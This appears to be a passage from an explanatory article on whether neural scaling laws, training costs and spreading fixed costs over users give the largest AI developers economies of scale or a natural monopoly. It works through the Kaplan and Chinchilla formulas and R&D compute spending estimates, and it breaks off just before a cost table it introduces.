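# Do neural scaling laws create economies of scale in AI development that favour the largest firms?

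## Economies of scale and how language models are made

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by computing a probability for every word that might come next, picking one, adding it to the text and repeating. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on these models. Developers have spent sharply more on each new generation, partly because of neural scaling laws. These are formulas, fitted to experiments, that predict how far a model's errors will fall when a developer trains a bigger model on more text with more computation. Once a model exists, its owner can let any number of customers use it for a fee. Some economists conclude that the business has strong economies of scale, so the largest firms have lower costs than everyone else and may end up with most of the market. This conclusion combines a finding from machine learning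 with several ideas from economics.

### From text to a working model

A language model contains a neural network, which is made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is an adjustable number called a parameter, or weight. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in 2019. Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion. Before the network processes text, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("tokenizer" might become "token" and "izer"), and turns each token into numbers. Companies also charge for the use of their models by the token.

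Training sets the parameters. The developer runs a passage of text through the network, compares the predicted probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. The developer repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. The loss measures the prediction error. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, so it is about 2.30 for a probability of 10%, 0.69 for 50%, and zero for 100%. A lower average loss on a large body of text kept out of training means that the model predicts language better in general.

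All of this takes arithmetic, and the amount of arithmetic is called compute. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. (People in the industry also use "compute" loosely for the chips themselves.) GPT-1, which OpenAI trained for a month in 2018 on eight graphics chips, took roughly 10<sup>20</sup> operations. A larger network needs more operations for each token, and a longer text has more tokens, so doubling both the parameters and the training text takes about four times the compute.

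The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science for policymakers, describes how developers build language models in stages. They first collect text, remove duplicates and filter out harmful or poor material. In pre-training, the model then learns to predict the next token in this text, which occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The resulting base model has learned a lot about language and the world but is awkward to use, since it may continue a question with more questions. Post-training turns it into something people will pay for. The developer trains the model further on worked examples or uses reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward may come from people who rate the answers or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Post-training has typically taken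 less compute than pre-training and much more human labour per unit of compute, although developers now replace some of that labour with artificially generated data.

The developer then builds the model into a product, with a chat window, filters and perhaps web access, and releases it to users. Each use is inference, which means running the finished model on a new input. When a person asks a chatbot to plan a holiday, for example, the model's parameters don't change.

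For most of the past decade, gains in capability came mainly from larger training runs. Since January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use. Reasoning models, for example, write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and each token in those steps adds to the cost. A developer pays for pre-training and post-training once per model, however many people use it, but pays for inference again with every question. It therefore cannot spread the cost of capability gained through longer reasoning over more customers.

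### Fixed cost, average cost and natural monopoly

Economists have names for those two kinds of expense. A fixed cost does not depend on how much a firm produces, and research and product design are standard examples. Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit. Average cost is total cost divided by the number of units. If a firm has a fixed cost *F* and a constant marginal cost *c*, and sells *Q* units, then

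average cost = *F*/*Q* + *c*.

Suppose a company spends $1 million writing a phone app and then $1 a year per customer on servers and support. In the first year, the average cost per customer is $101 with 10,000 customers, $2 with a million, $1.10 with ten million and $1.05 with twenty million. Growth lowers the average cost a lot at first but very little later, because the fixed cost per customer shrinks towards zero while the cost of servers and support stays at $1 per customer.

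A firm has economies of scale if its average cost falls as its output grows. The open textbook CORE Econ's *Economies of scale and the cost advantages of large-scale production* uses the term in a narrower technical sense, for production in which doubling every input more than doubles the output. For example, a taxi firm with twice the cars and drivers can make more than twice the trips because a car is now nearer to each passenger. An app company's average cost can fall without this property. Its servers may be no more efficient at twenty million customers than at ten thousand, but its fixed costs are spread over more customers. Writers on AI nearly always mean this spreading of fixed costs when they refer to economies of scale. CORE Econ also lists a cost advantage unrelated to technology, which is that big buyers can get better terms from their suppliers, and a disadvantage, which is that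 growing firms have to add layers of management.

Economies of scope are a close relative. They exist when one firm can make several products more cheaply than separate firms could make them, usually because the products share an input. A language model is an extreme case of a shared input. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, give the example of one model that drafts holiday itineraries and also checks computer code, with only minor adjustment between the two. (A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many uses; language models are the best-known sort.)

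Natural monopoly is a stronger condition than either. UN ESCWA's *Natural monopoly*, a glossary entry that R. S. Khemani and D. M. Shapiro first compiled for the OECD in 1993, defines it as a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more firms could together. Khemani and Shapiro add that the condition comes from the technology, often together with the size of demand, and not from anything governments or rivals do. Local water and electricity networks are the usual examples, since a second set of pipes or wires down the same street would double the cost and carry no more water or power.

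In the app example, the saving from having a single firm shrinks proportionally as demand grows. If a million people want the app, one company can serve them all for $2 million, while two companies would spend $3 million between them because each has to write its own version. If twenty million people want it, one company would spend $21 million and two would spend $22 million. The market still meets the definition of a natural monopoly because one firm is cheaper, but the saving is now under 5 percent, and a rival whose app people like slightly better could easily survive. For this reason, CORE Econ's *Firms and markets with decreasing long-run average costs* defines a natural monopoly as a market where the average cost curve slopes down steeply enough that competition cannot last.

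The economics blog post *Economies of Scope Are Underappreciated*, from Knowledge Problem, points out that falling average cost is enough for natural monopoly only when a firm sells a single well-defined product and demand is stable. AI developers sell many products from one model, and demand for them has grown very fast, so falling average cost alone does not show that AI development is a natural monopoly.

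### Three claims that often appear as one

Arguments about scale in AI usually contain three separate claims. The scaling claim is that a bigger training run gives a better model. The cost claim is that a firm with more users pays less per user. The concentration claim is that the largest firms therefore win. Vipra and Korinek made all three in September 2023. They inferred from the scaling laws that better models need more compute, which is expensive. Training is a fixed cost and each use costs little, so average cost falls with use, and a newcomer has to operate at large scale before its costs are competitive. They argued that this, together with scarce talent, data and chips, pushes the market for the most capable models towards natural monopoly, although they expected intense competition among models behind the frontier, where chips and engineers are easier to get. They noted that a single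 producer would in principle be efficient, because several firms that each train a large model for the same tasks duplicate spending, but they worried about how a single producer would use its power over prices.

A scaling law supports only the scaling claim, and only in a limited form. It describes how loss falls as a developer scales up the same methods. A lower loss tends to go with greater usefulness but is not the same as usefulness. The law also does not rule out that a developer with better methods could reach the same loss with a fraction of the compute.

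The cost claim is about *F*/*Q*, and no scaling law contains *Q*. Spreading a fixed cost over more users would lower the cost per user just as much if extra compute could not improve the model. Scaling laws give developers a motive to keep raising *F*, if they can count on more compute to lower the loss. The larger *F* is, the more it matters how many users share it. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, a revision of their earlier paper, add that such regularities make the outlay easier to justify because they reduce a company's uncertainty when it decides whether to invest.

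How far average cost falls with volume depends on the cost of training relative to the cost of serving each query. A lecture slide from the University of Cambridge uses the illustrative figures of £100 million to train a large model and £0.0001 to answer one more query. At a billion queries, training adds 10 pence to the cost of each, and the cost of serving is negligible. At a trillion queries, the two costs are equal. A firm that doubles its volume from there cuts its average cost by only a quarter. The real figures have to be established from evidence, as does the number of months a model earns money before a better one replaces it. A shorter life leaves less time to spread the training cost.

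The concentration claim also depends on three further conditions. The leader's cost advantage must be large compared with the differences in quality, price and convenience that lead customers to choose one product over another. Smaller rivals must have no cheaper way to make a comparable model, whether through better methods or by learning from the leader's outputs. And the leader must stay ahead as new models replace old ones. These conditions hold in some industries with high fixed costs and fail in others. CORE Econ contrasts internet search, where Google's early scale made it very hard for later entrants to compete, with film-making. Films, like software, cost a lot to make and almost nothing to copy, but many studios compete because an audience that has seen one film will pay to see a different one. In an article on why technology markets concentrate, Barwise lists high fixed costs and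 near-zero marginal costs as one cause among many.

Vipra and Korinek's work shows that economies of scale can persist while competition increases. In 2023, they described OpenAI's GPT-4 as clearly ahead of its competitors. Fourteen months later, they still considered foundation models a classic case of economies of scale, and growth in training budgets had, if anything, strengthened their case. But they now described competition among the leading developers as fierce, with prices that by many accounts barely covered the cost of serving users. They still thought the market might become concentrated later.

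### Two meanings of "largest firm"

The concentration claim is also ambiguous because "largest" has two possible meanings. It can refer to the AI developers with the biggest budgets for building models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, or to the technology companies with the most capital and data centres, such as Microsoft, Amazon or Alphabet, Google's parent. Alphabet fits both descriptions, as it owns the developer Google DeepMind. Investment has linked most of the others. Microsoft had put close to $14 billion into OpenAI by November 2024, and Amazon and Alphabet had both invested in Anthropic, a competitor of Google DeepMind.

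The two kinds of firm would gain from scale in different ways. Spreading the cost of training favours the developer that gets the most use out of a single model. Capital and data centres help a company pay for training, and they earn money from other people's models as well as its own. Under the terms Vipra and Korinek described in 2023, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, both for training and for serving users.

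The same market can look more or less concentrated depending on whether sales are counted by seller or by model developer. Korinek and Vipra's figures for the end of 2023 put OpenAI's own products at 39 percent of spending on generative AI and Microsoft's at 30 percent. These are two strong competitors if sales are counted by seller, but a single one with 69 percent if they are counted by developer, because Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's models.

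Capital alone did not guarantee a leading model, either. Meta was one of the richest companies in the world when it released its first Llama model in February 2023, but the model was clearly behind the frontier. Korinek and Vipra argue that giving it away was the only way for Meta to matter in the market.

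## How model loss falls with compute, data and parameters

The scaling claim rests on experiments in which researchers train many models of different sizes and fit a curve to the results. In the best-known early set, reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI trained Transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all of today's language models. The models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and were trained on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The researchers recorded each model's loss on text kept out of training.

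The loss depended strongly on the amounts of parameters, data and compute, and followed a power law in each. In a power law, multiplying the input by a given factor multiplies the output by the same amount wherever on the curve one starts. The shape of the network mattered little. A wide network with 6 layers came within 3 percent of the loss of a narrower one with 48.

### Kaplan's formulas and what they imply

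Write *N* for the number of parameters, *D* for the number of training tokens and *C* for compute. The fitted laws are:

loss = (*N*<sub>c</sub>/*N*)<sup>0.076</sup>, when only the number of parameters holds the model back

loss = (*D*<sub>c</sub>/*D*)<sup>0.095</sup>, when only the amount of text does

loss = (*C*<sub>c</sub>/*C*)<sup>0.050</sup>, when compute is scarce and the developer divides it in the best way between a bigger model and more text

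The constants *N*<sub>c</sub>, *D*<sub>c</sub> and *C*<sub>c</sub> depend on details such as how the software splits text into tokens. The exponents matter more, and they are small. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10<sup>−0.05</sup>, or 0.89, a cut of about 11 percent. Halving the loss takes 2<sup>1/0.05</sup> = 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, times the compute.

Each further 11 percent cut in loss needs ten times the compute of the one before. A scaling law therefore describes steeply diminishing returns, which are close to the opposite of economies of scale in the narrow textbook sense.

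The first two laws cover cases in which either parameters or text is the only limit. Kaplan and colleagues combined them into one formula for the general case:

loss = [(*N*<sub>c</sub>/*N*)<sup>*a*/*b*</sup> + *D*<sub>c</sub>/*D*]<sup>*b*</sup>, with *a* ≈ 0.076 and *b* ≈ 0.10

With a very large amount of text, the second term in the brackets approaches zero and the formula reduces to the parameter law. With a very large model and little text, the first term approaches zero, leaving the data law. Between these extremes, a developer who enlarges only the model or only the dataset soon gets little further reduction in loss for the money.

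In 2020, "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" recommended that developers with more compute spend most of it on a larger model. The best number of parameters grew as *C*<sup>0.73</sup> and the best amount of text only as *C*<sup>0.27</sup>, where *C* is compute, so ten times the compute called for roughly 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the text. The paper's discussion says that "Big models may be more important than big data." Developers followed this approach. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion and Microsoft and Nvidia's MT-NLG had 530 billion, but all three were trained on around 300 billion tokens.

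Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trends bending at the top of their range, but they knew the trends had to bend somewhere, because nobody can predict every next word of a text and so no model can reach zero loss. They had no theory to explain the laws, and warned that without one it was hard to tell when to trust them.

### Chinchilla and the loss that no budget can remove

Two years later, a DeepMind team repeated the exercise with larger models and reached different advice. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula:

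loss = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>0.34</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>0.28</sup>, with *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4 and *B* = 410.7

*E* is the irreducible loss, which would remain even for a perfect model because language is not fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for a limited number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for a limited amount of training text. These two terms make up the reducible loss, the only part that a bigger budget can lower.

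The advice follows from the formula. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token (two to make the prediction and about four to work out the adjustments), so *C* ≈ 6*ND*. A fixed budget therefore fixes the product of *N* and *D*, and a developer who makes the model 1 percent bigger must train it on about 1 percent less text. The larger model lowers the second term by 0.34 percent, while the lost text raises the third term by 0.28 percent. At the best split these two changes cancel, so the two terms stay in constant proportion as the budget grows. Since the exponents 0.34 and 0.28 are close, *N* and *D* have to grow at nearly the same rate. *N* grows as *C*<sup>0.46</sup> and *D* as *C*<sup>0.54</sup>, so ten times the compute should go into about 2.9 times the parameters and 3.5 times the text. Two other methods gave exponents even closer to one half.

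By this reckoning, the largest models of the day had too many parameters for the amount of text they were trained on. Hoffmann and colleagues tested the idea by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, with about as much compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and more than four times its training text, and its loss was lower on every text collection in the comparison. It was also cheaper to run. However, some of the gain came from a better training algorithm, and the full-scale comparison included only two models.

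Larger models also need more training text. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with a trillion parameters would need about 21 trillion tokens and 220 times the compute used to train Gopher. A developer with enough chips but too little text can't reach the loss that the scaling curve predicts.

### Why 0.155 and 0.050 measure different things

The Chinchilla formula also predicts how loss falls with compute. If the number of parameters grows as *C*<sup>0.46</sup> and the amount of data as *C*<sup>0.54</sup>, the second term falls as *C* raised to −0.34 × 0.46 and the third as *C* raised to −0.28 × 0.54. Both exponents are about −0.155 (the small difference is due to rounding), so the reducible loss falls as *C*<sup>−0.155</sup>. Ten times the compute cuts it by 30 percent, and halving it takes about 88 times the compute.

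That exponent looks much larger than Kaplan's 0.050, but Kaplan's applies to the whole loss and this one applies only to the part above *E*. The following table gives the formula's predictions from Chinchilla's budget upwards, assuming the best split between parameters and text. The last column converts the loss into the probability that the model typically gives to the correct next token (a geometric mean).

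| Training compute | Reducible loss | Total loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinchilla's budget (about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations) | 0.22 | 1.92 | 14.7% |
| 10 times as much | 0.16 | 1.85 | 15.7% |
| 100 times as much | 0.11 | 1.80 | 16.5% |
| 1,000 times as much | 0.08 | 1.77 | 17.0% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.69 | 18.4% |

The first tenfold increase in compute lowers total loss by only 3.5 percent in the Chinchilla formula, compared with 11 percent in Kaplan's. Although the Chinchilla formula has the larger exponent, it predicts smaller percentage reductions in total loss at large budgets because most of the remaining loss is irreducible. At small budgets the two formulas give similar reductions. Around 10<sup>20</sup> operations, which is within the range that Kaplan's group studied, reducible loss makes up about a third of the Chinchilla formula's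 total, so the effective exponent for total loss is about a third of 0.155, or 0.05, which is about the same as Kaplan's.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, showed in more detail how the same underlying curve could produce both results. Kaplan's group had left out the embedding parameters, which make up the table that turns each token into numbers. In a large model this table is a negligible share of the total, but in a tiny one it can be most of it. Pearce and Song generated artificial training results from the Chinchilla formula, restricted them to model sizes like Kaplan's and left out the embedding parameters. The best model size then appeared to grow as *C*<sup>0.74</sup> to *C*<sup>0.78</sup>, close to Kaplan's 0.73. When they also fitted a curve without an irreducible term, the loss exponent came out at 0.066 to 0.069, against 0.057 in the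 version of Kaplan's fit that they used for comparison. (The 0.050 above includes a correction for how many tokens the model processes between adjustments.)

Experiments point the same way. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, analysed over 900 training runs. They first imitated Kaplan's set-up and got an exponent for model size of about 0.85, near the 0.88 that Kaplan's group had found before its own corrections. They then changed one thing at a time:

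- Counting the arithmetic in the network's last layer brought the exponent down to 0.70.
- Shortening the warm-up, the opening phase in which the size of the adjustments gradually increases, brought it to 0.60. The original warm-up had been so long that small models were still in it when they should have finished.
- Tuning the training settings separately for each model size brought it to between 0.50 and 0.52, which is Chinchilla's answer.

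DeepMind attributed the gap to Kaplan's group not matching the learning-rate decay to the length of each training run. Porian and colleagues also tested this explanation and found that matching them closed little of the gap.

The revised advice has held up fairly well since. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) partly reconstructed DeepMind's data and refitted the formula, which raised the exponent for reducible loss from 0.155 to 0.178. On that fit, halving the reducible loss takes 49 times the compute instead of 88. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the parameter counts in the DeepMind paper differed by up to 15 percent from those implied by its descriptions of the models. Refitting the formula with three versions of the counts left the best ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter each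 time.

The form of the equation is in more doubt than the advice. Chinchilla's formula adds a penalty for limited parameters to a penalty for limited text, so the benefit of more text cannot depend on the size of the model. In *Skaling* (2026), Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues at Meta found that increasing text and parameters together lowers the loss by more than the sum of the separate effects. Their formula keeps Chinchilla's terms but raises the sum of the two penalties to a power *k*, much as Kaplan's combined formula did. When *k* is 1, it is the same as Chinchilla's. They estimate that the ratios of text to parameters recommended by the two formulas differ by up to a hundredfold at the budgets of the largest developers.

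### Scaling reinforcement learning

All of this concerns pre-training. Developers now also put large amounts of compute into reinforcement learning, but until 2025 they had no comparable formula for it. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, a group led from Meta and several universities, looked for one in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), using over 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for one hour). They gave models mathematics problems with checkable answers, rewarded correct solutions and tracked the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed.

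The pass rate followed an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute:

pass rate = *R*<sub>0</sub> + (*A* − *R*<sub>0</sub>) / (1 + (*C*<sub>mid</sub>/*C*)<sup>*B*</sup>)

*R*<sub>0</sub> is the starting pass rate, *A* is the ceiling, *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the compute needed to reach half of the possible gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. If *B* were 1, ten times *C*<sub>mid</sub> would give 91 percent of the possible gain and a hundred times would give 99 percent. After that, more compute with the same model and problems would barely raise the pass rate.

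The ceiling depends on the training recipe as well as the size of the model. Larger models had higher ceilings. Most changes to the recipe affected only how fast a model approached its ceiling, but some moved the ceiling itself. Storing the numbers in the network's last step more precisely raised it from a pass rate of 0.52 to 0.61, which the old recipe could not have reached with any amount of compute. Khatri and colleagues also found that a recipe that leads with little compute can fall behind with more, although the fitted curve often shows this early. They used the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run to predict its course to 100,000, and the real run followed the prediction closely.

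Reinforcement learning could grow quickly because it started from a small share of training compute. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for its R1-Zero model, or 3.75 percent of the compute used for pre-training. OpenAI increased its use more than tenfold between two successive reasoning models, o1 and o3. Starting from 3.75 percent, one tenfold increase would bring reinforcement learning to more than a third of pre-training compute, and a second would make it larger than pre-training. Growth at that rate can last only a few model generations before the total compute budget limits it.

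A developer with plenty of compute for reinforcement learning may still benefit from an expensive base model. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* using chess, where complete sweeps are feasible. They trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games and then applied reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. The loss after pre-training predicted how well a model would solve puzzles after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Puzzle scores followed an S-curve as reinforcement learning compute increased. In the middle of the curve, each tenfold increase in compute added a fixed number of points, and that number was larger for models that had seen more games. A run with a single language model of 1 billion parameters on mathematical text showed the same pattern.

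So pre-training and reinforcement learning complement each other, and a developer that does more pre-training gains more from reinforcement learning. The best share of compute for reinforcement learning also rose with total compute, from 5 to 32 percent for the chess model with 20 million parameters. Chess models are tiny and their puzzles have one right answer, so those percentages may not carry over to commercial models, but the rising share fits what developers have done.

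### Compute at the time of use

A developer can also spend compute after training, by letting the model reason for longer or try a problem many times. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) summarises research showing that such methods improve reasoning. The returns diminish here as well. In the simplest case, repeated attempts, a model with a probability *p* of solving a problem in one attempt has a probability of 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> of solving it at least once in *n* attempts. With *p* at 3.8 percent, the probability of at least one success in a hundred attempts is about 98 percent.

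Real sets of problems behave differently because their difficulty varies. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, gave a base model from Alibaba's Qwen family a set of planning problems called BoxNet. It solved 3.8 percent of them in one attempt and only 34 percent within 1,024 attempts. Some problems had a fair chance of being solved on any attempt, but most had such a small chance that a thousand attempts barely helped. The extra compute also helps only if something can pick out the correct answer from the candidates, which is easy for code with tests but hard for legal advice.

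After reinforcement learning on mathematics, the same model solved 9.9 percent of the BoxNet problems at the first attempt and 51 percent within 1,024 attempts. More often, though, Cheng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised success at the first attempt but lowered it within 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. In the written solutions they compared, the trained model used fewer distinct strategies per question than the base model (2.66 on average against 3.24), although about one in eight of its answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 attempts at that question. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in chess, where success at the first attempt kept rising while success within 16 attempts stayed nearly flat for the larger models.

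If reinforcement learning mostly makes a model immediately choose a strategy that it would otherwise have found after many tries, then the developer pays once for training and less for each question after that. For example, if training raises the chance of success on a type of problem from 5 to 20 percent, a user needs 5 attempts on average instead of 20. That saving is worth far more to a developer with a hundred million users than to one with a hundred thousand, so this kind of training strengthens economies of scale.

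### Predictable returns and the risk of a big investment

Diminishing returns would normally discourage a company from spending ten times as much, but scaling laws also reduce its uncertainty, as Korinek and Vipra noted. According to Videau and colleagues, the leading developers forecast their largest pre-training runs almost entirely from a simple curve of loss against compute, fitted to cheap runs with a fixed ratio of text to parameters.

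Videau and colleagues tested such forecasts by fitting formulas to runs of up to about 10<sup>21</sup> operations and then predicting the loss of three runs ten times as large. Chinchilla's formula was off by 5.2 percent on average, which is more than the 3.5 percent by which a tenfold increase in compute lowers loss in the table above. Their own formula was off by 0.7 percent. On a second collection of runs, published by another group, it did only slightly better than Chinchilla's (2.3 against 2.5 percent), so the improvement may not be general. They also found that a set of small runs using about a fifteenth of the compute of one target run was enough to forecast its loss within 1.2 percent.

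Forecasts for reinforcement learning are less settled. Khatri and colleagues extrapolated to only two to three times the compute they had fitted, and Cheng and colleagues found that the reliability of the fitted curves varied with the mix of training problems and the subject of the test. Companies still plan with such forecasts. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a framework for choosing pre-training designs by how they scale, and a long reinforcement learning run in which scores kept rising in proportion to the logarithm of compute. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta presented its Muse Spark model as a step on a "scaling ladder", on which Meta trains a larger model only after the current one has confirmed its expectations.

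Predictability helps large firms more than small ones in one respect, because only a firm that can raise the money for a large training run can act on the forecast. But the formulas are public and pilot runs are cheap, so a smaller developer can use both to get the most out of its own budget and to work out how far behind the leader it will be. Under the Chinchilla formula, a firm with a tenth of the leader's compute and the same methods ends up with a reducible loss 43 percent higher. The gap in total loss is already small at Chinchilla's budget and shrinks further as both firms grow. Better methods would change the comparison because they shift the whole curve.

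### From lower loss to better performance

Whether that small gap matters depends on how much a lower loss helps users. Kaplan and colleagues left this question open in 2020, but suggested that a smooth improvement in loss might hide abrupt changes in what a model can do.

Chinchilla and Gopher, which took about the same compute to train, show roughly how a difference in loss relates to test scores. The Chinchilla formula, applied to each model's size and amount of training text, gives losses of about 1.92 for Chinchilla and 1.97 for Gopher, a difference of 2.4 percent. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6 percent correctly and Gopher 60.0 percent, so Chinchilla gave about a fifth fewer wrong answers. On BIG-bench, a varied collection of reasoning and language tasks, they scored 65.1 and 54.4 percent. The relation is looser in individual subjects.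 Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four of the 57 MMLU subjects, including college mathematics, where it scored 32 percent and Gopher 37.

Shen and colleagues found a tighter link in chess, where the model size that gave the lowest loss for a given amount of compute was also close to the size that solved the most puzzles. This is a favourable case because the model predicted chess moves in training and chose chess moves in the test. Commercial models learn from general text and then have to do specific jobs, and skills can transfer unevenly. Cheng and colleagues found that two models trained by reinforcement learning on the same mathematics problems both improved at mathematics, but their scores moved in opposite directions on many tasks in other fields.

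None of these studies measured paid work, such as preparing a tax return or fixing a fault in a company's software. Such jobs usually take many steps, and a mistake at any step can spoil the result. A model that gets each step wrong 5 percent of the time completes a 20-step job without a mistake 36 percent of the time. If the error rate falls to 3.5 percent, that figure rises to 49 percent. A modest improvement per step could therefore turn an unreliable assistant into one that a business will pay for. On a short job that the current model almost always gets right, the same improvement is worth next to nothing, and the customer may as well buy the cheaper model. The value of the next tenfold increase in compute thus depends on factors that a formula relating loss to compute does not include, namely which jobs customers want done, how many customers there are and what they will pay.

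## What a model costs to develop and how the cost is spread over users

Developers pay for compute in dollars, so the size of the fixed cost depends first on the price of a training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, turned operations into money with this formula:

cost = operations / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

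Peak speed is the maximum number of operations a chip can do per second, about 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> for Nvidia's H800, a chip sold in China. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chip reaches in practice, which is low because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Denain and Wu assumed utilisation of 15 to 35 percent for pre-training, and less for reinforcement learning, where the model has to write out its attempts before it can learn from them. They put the price of an hour on one chip at $1.50 to $3.00. The 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

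At 25 percent utilisation, one chip does about 8.9 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations an hour, so a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations needs 112 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $225 million. The most favourable values in the ranges for utilisation and price give a cost of $120 million, and the least favourable give $560 million. An outsider who knew the exact number of operations could therefore still be wrong about the cost by a factor of nearly five.

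At the same middle rates, the 10<sup>20</sup> operations of GPT-1 would cost about $225 today. Chinchilla's training run would cost $1.3 million, and a run a thousand times larger would cost $1.3 billion. The last tenfold increase, from a hundred to a thousand times Chinchilla's computation, adds about $1.2 billion to the cost and, under the Chinchilla formula, lowers the total loss by less than 2 percent.

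*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated the cost of final training runs, counting energy and the share of the hardware's value that each run used up. It put GPT-4's at about $40 million and found that the cost of the most expensive runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If that growth continued, the largest runs would pass $1 billion in 2027.

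Total spending on compute has grown faster than that. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its spending has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. These totals include the cost of serving users as well as developing models.

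### The final run is the smaller part of the bill

The cost of training a model usually means the cost of the final run, which produces the released model. Before that run, a developer runs experiments at several scales, generates artificial training data, tests ideas that don't work and trains models it never releases. Companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute among these activities, but Denain and Wu could estimate the split for three companies.

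For OpenAI, they used an earlier Epoch AI estimate for 2024. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, they took spending on research and development (R&D) compute from the documents both firms published for their January 2026 share listings in Hong Kong. They estimated the final-run cost of each model the two firms had released using the formula above, with 50,000 random draws of utilisation and price to measure the uncertainty in the total. Because a developer pays for most of the work on a model some months before release, they matched each period of spending with the models released one quarter later.

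| Company | Spending on R&D compute | Share that went to final runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI (2024) | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

These shares are rough estimates. MiniMax's depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video generator whose final run cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models the share drops to 12.2 percent, but that is too low because the spending total still includes the research behind them. Z.ai's total covers only rented computing, not research on machines it owns, so its true share is probably lower than 12.3 percent. Experiments also tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending. These problems are unlikely to overturn the main result, that all three firms used most of their R&D compute for work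 other than the final runs of the models they released.

OpenAI's fixed cost was thus about ten times the price of its final runs, before salaries. Counting only the final run, as in the widely quoted figure for the Chinese developer DeepSeek, leaves out most of the cost. Salaries add substantially to the total. Epoch AI's breakdown of company accounts for part of 2025 put total staff costs at about a third of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and two fifths at Z.ai.

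No firm has published enough detail to establish what its 2026 final runs cost, but OpenAI's total compute spending allows a rough estimate. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) put inference at 40 percent of OpenAI's compute in 2025. If that share was the same in 2026, and final runs again took about a tenth of the rest, OpenAI would spend about $2.9 billion on final runs that year, divided among all the models it released. A change in either share would change this estimate a lot.

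These proportions matter for the scaling argument because a scaling law forecasts the result of a training run, and training runs on that scale use only a tenth to a quarter of R&D compute. Much of the rest goes to finding better methods, and no formula predicts how much improvement a further $100 million of experiments will bring. The experiments also produce knowledge that rivals may pick up without paying for it. Denain and Wu reasoned that a firm behind the frontier should therefore need fewer experiments and use a larger share of its compute for final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction and Z.ai doesn't, but estimates for three companies, with wide error bars, are too few to settle the question.

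The fixed cost of developing a model depends on the developer's choices as well as on the technology. In the table, OpenAI spent 35 times as much on R&D compute as MiniMax, yet both companies had models on the market. An electricity company can't build a thirty-fifth of a grid, but an AI developer can spend less on research and accept a lower-quality model.

### Average cost, worked through

For a language model, the average cost of a million tokens is *F*/*q* + *c*, where *q* is the number of tokens in millions. Suppose a developer spends $5 billion on a model (*F*) and 50 cents on serving each million tokens (*c*). The last column of the table compares one firm that serves the whole market with two firms that each develop their own model and divide the same customers between them.

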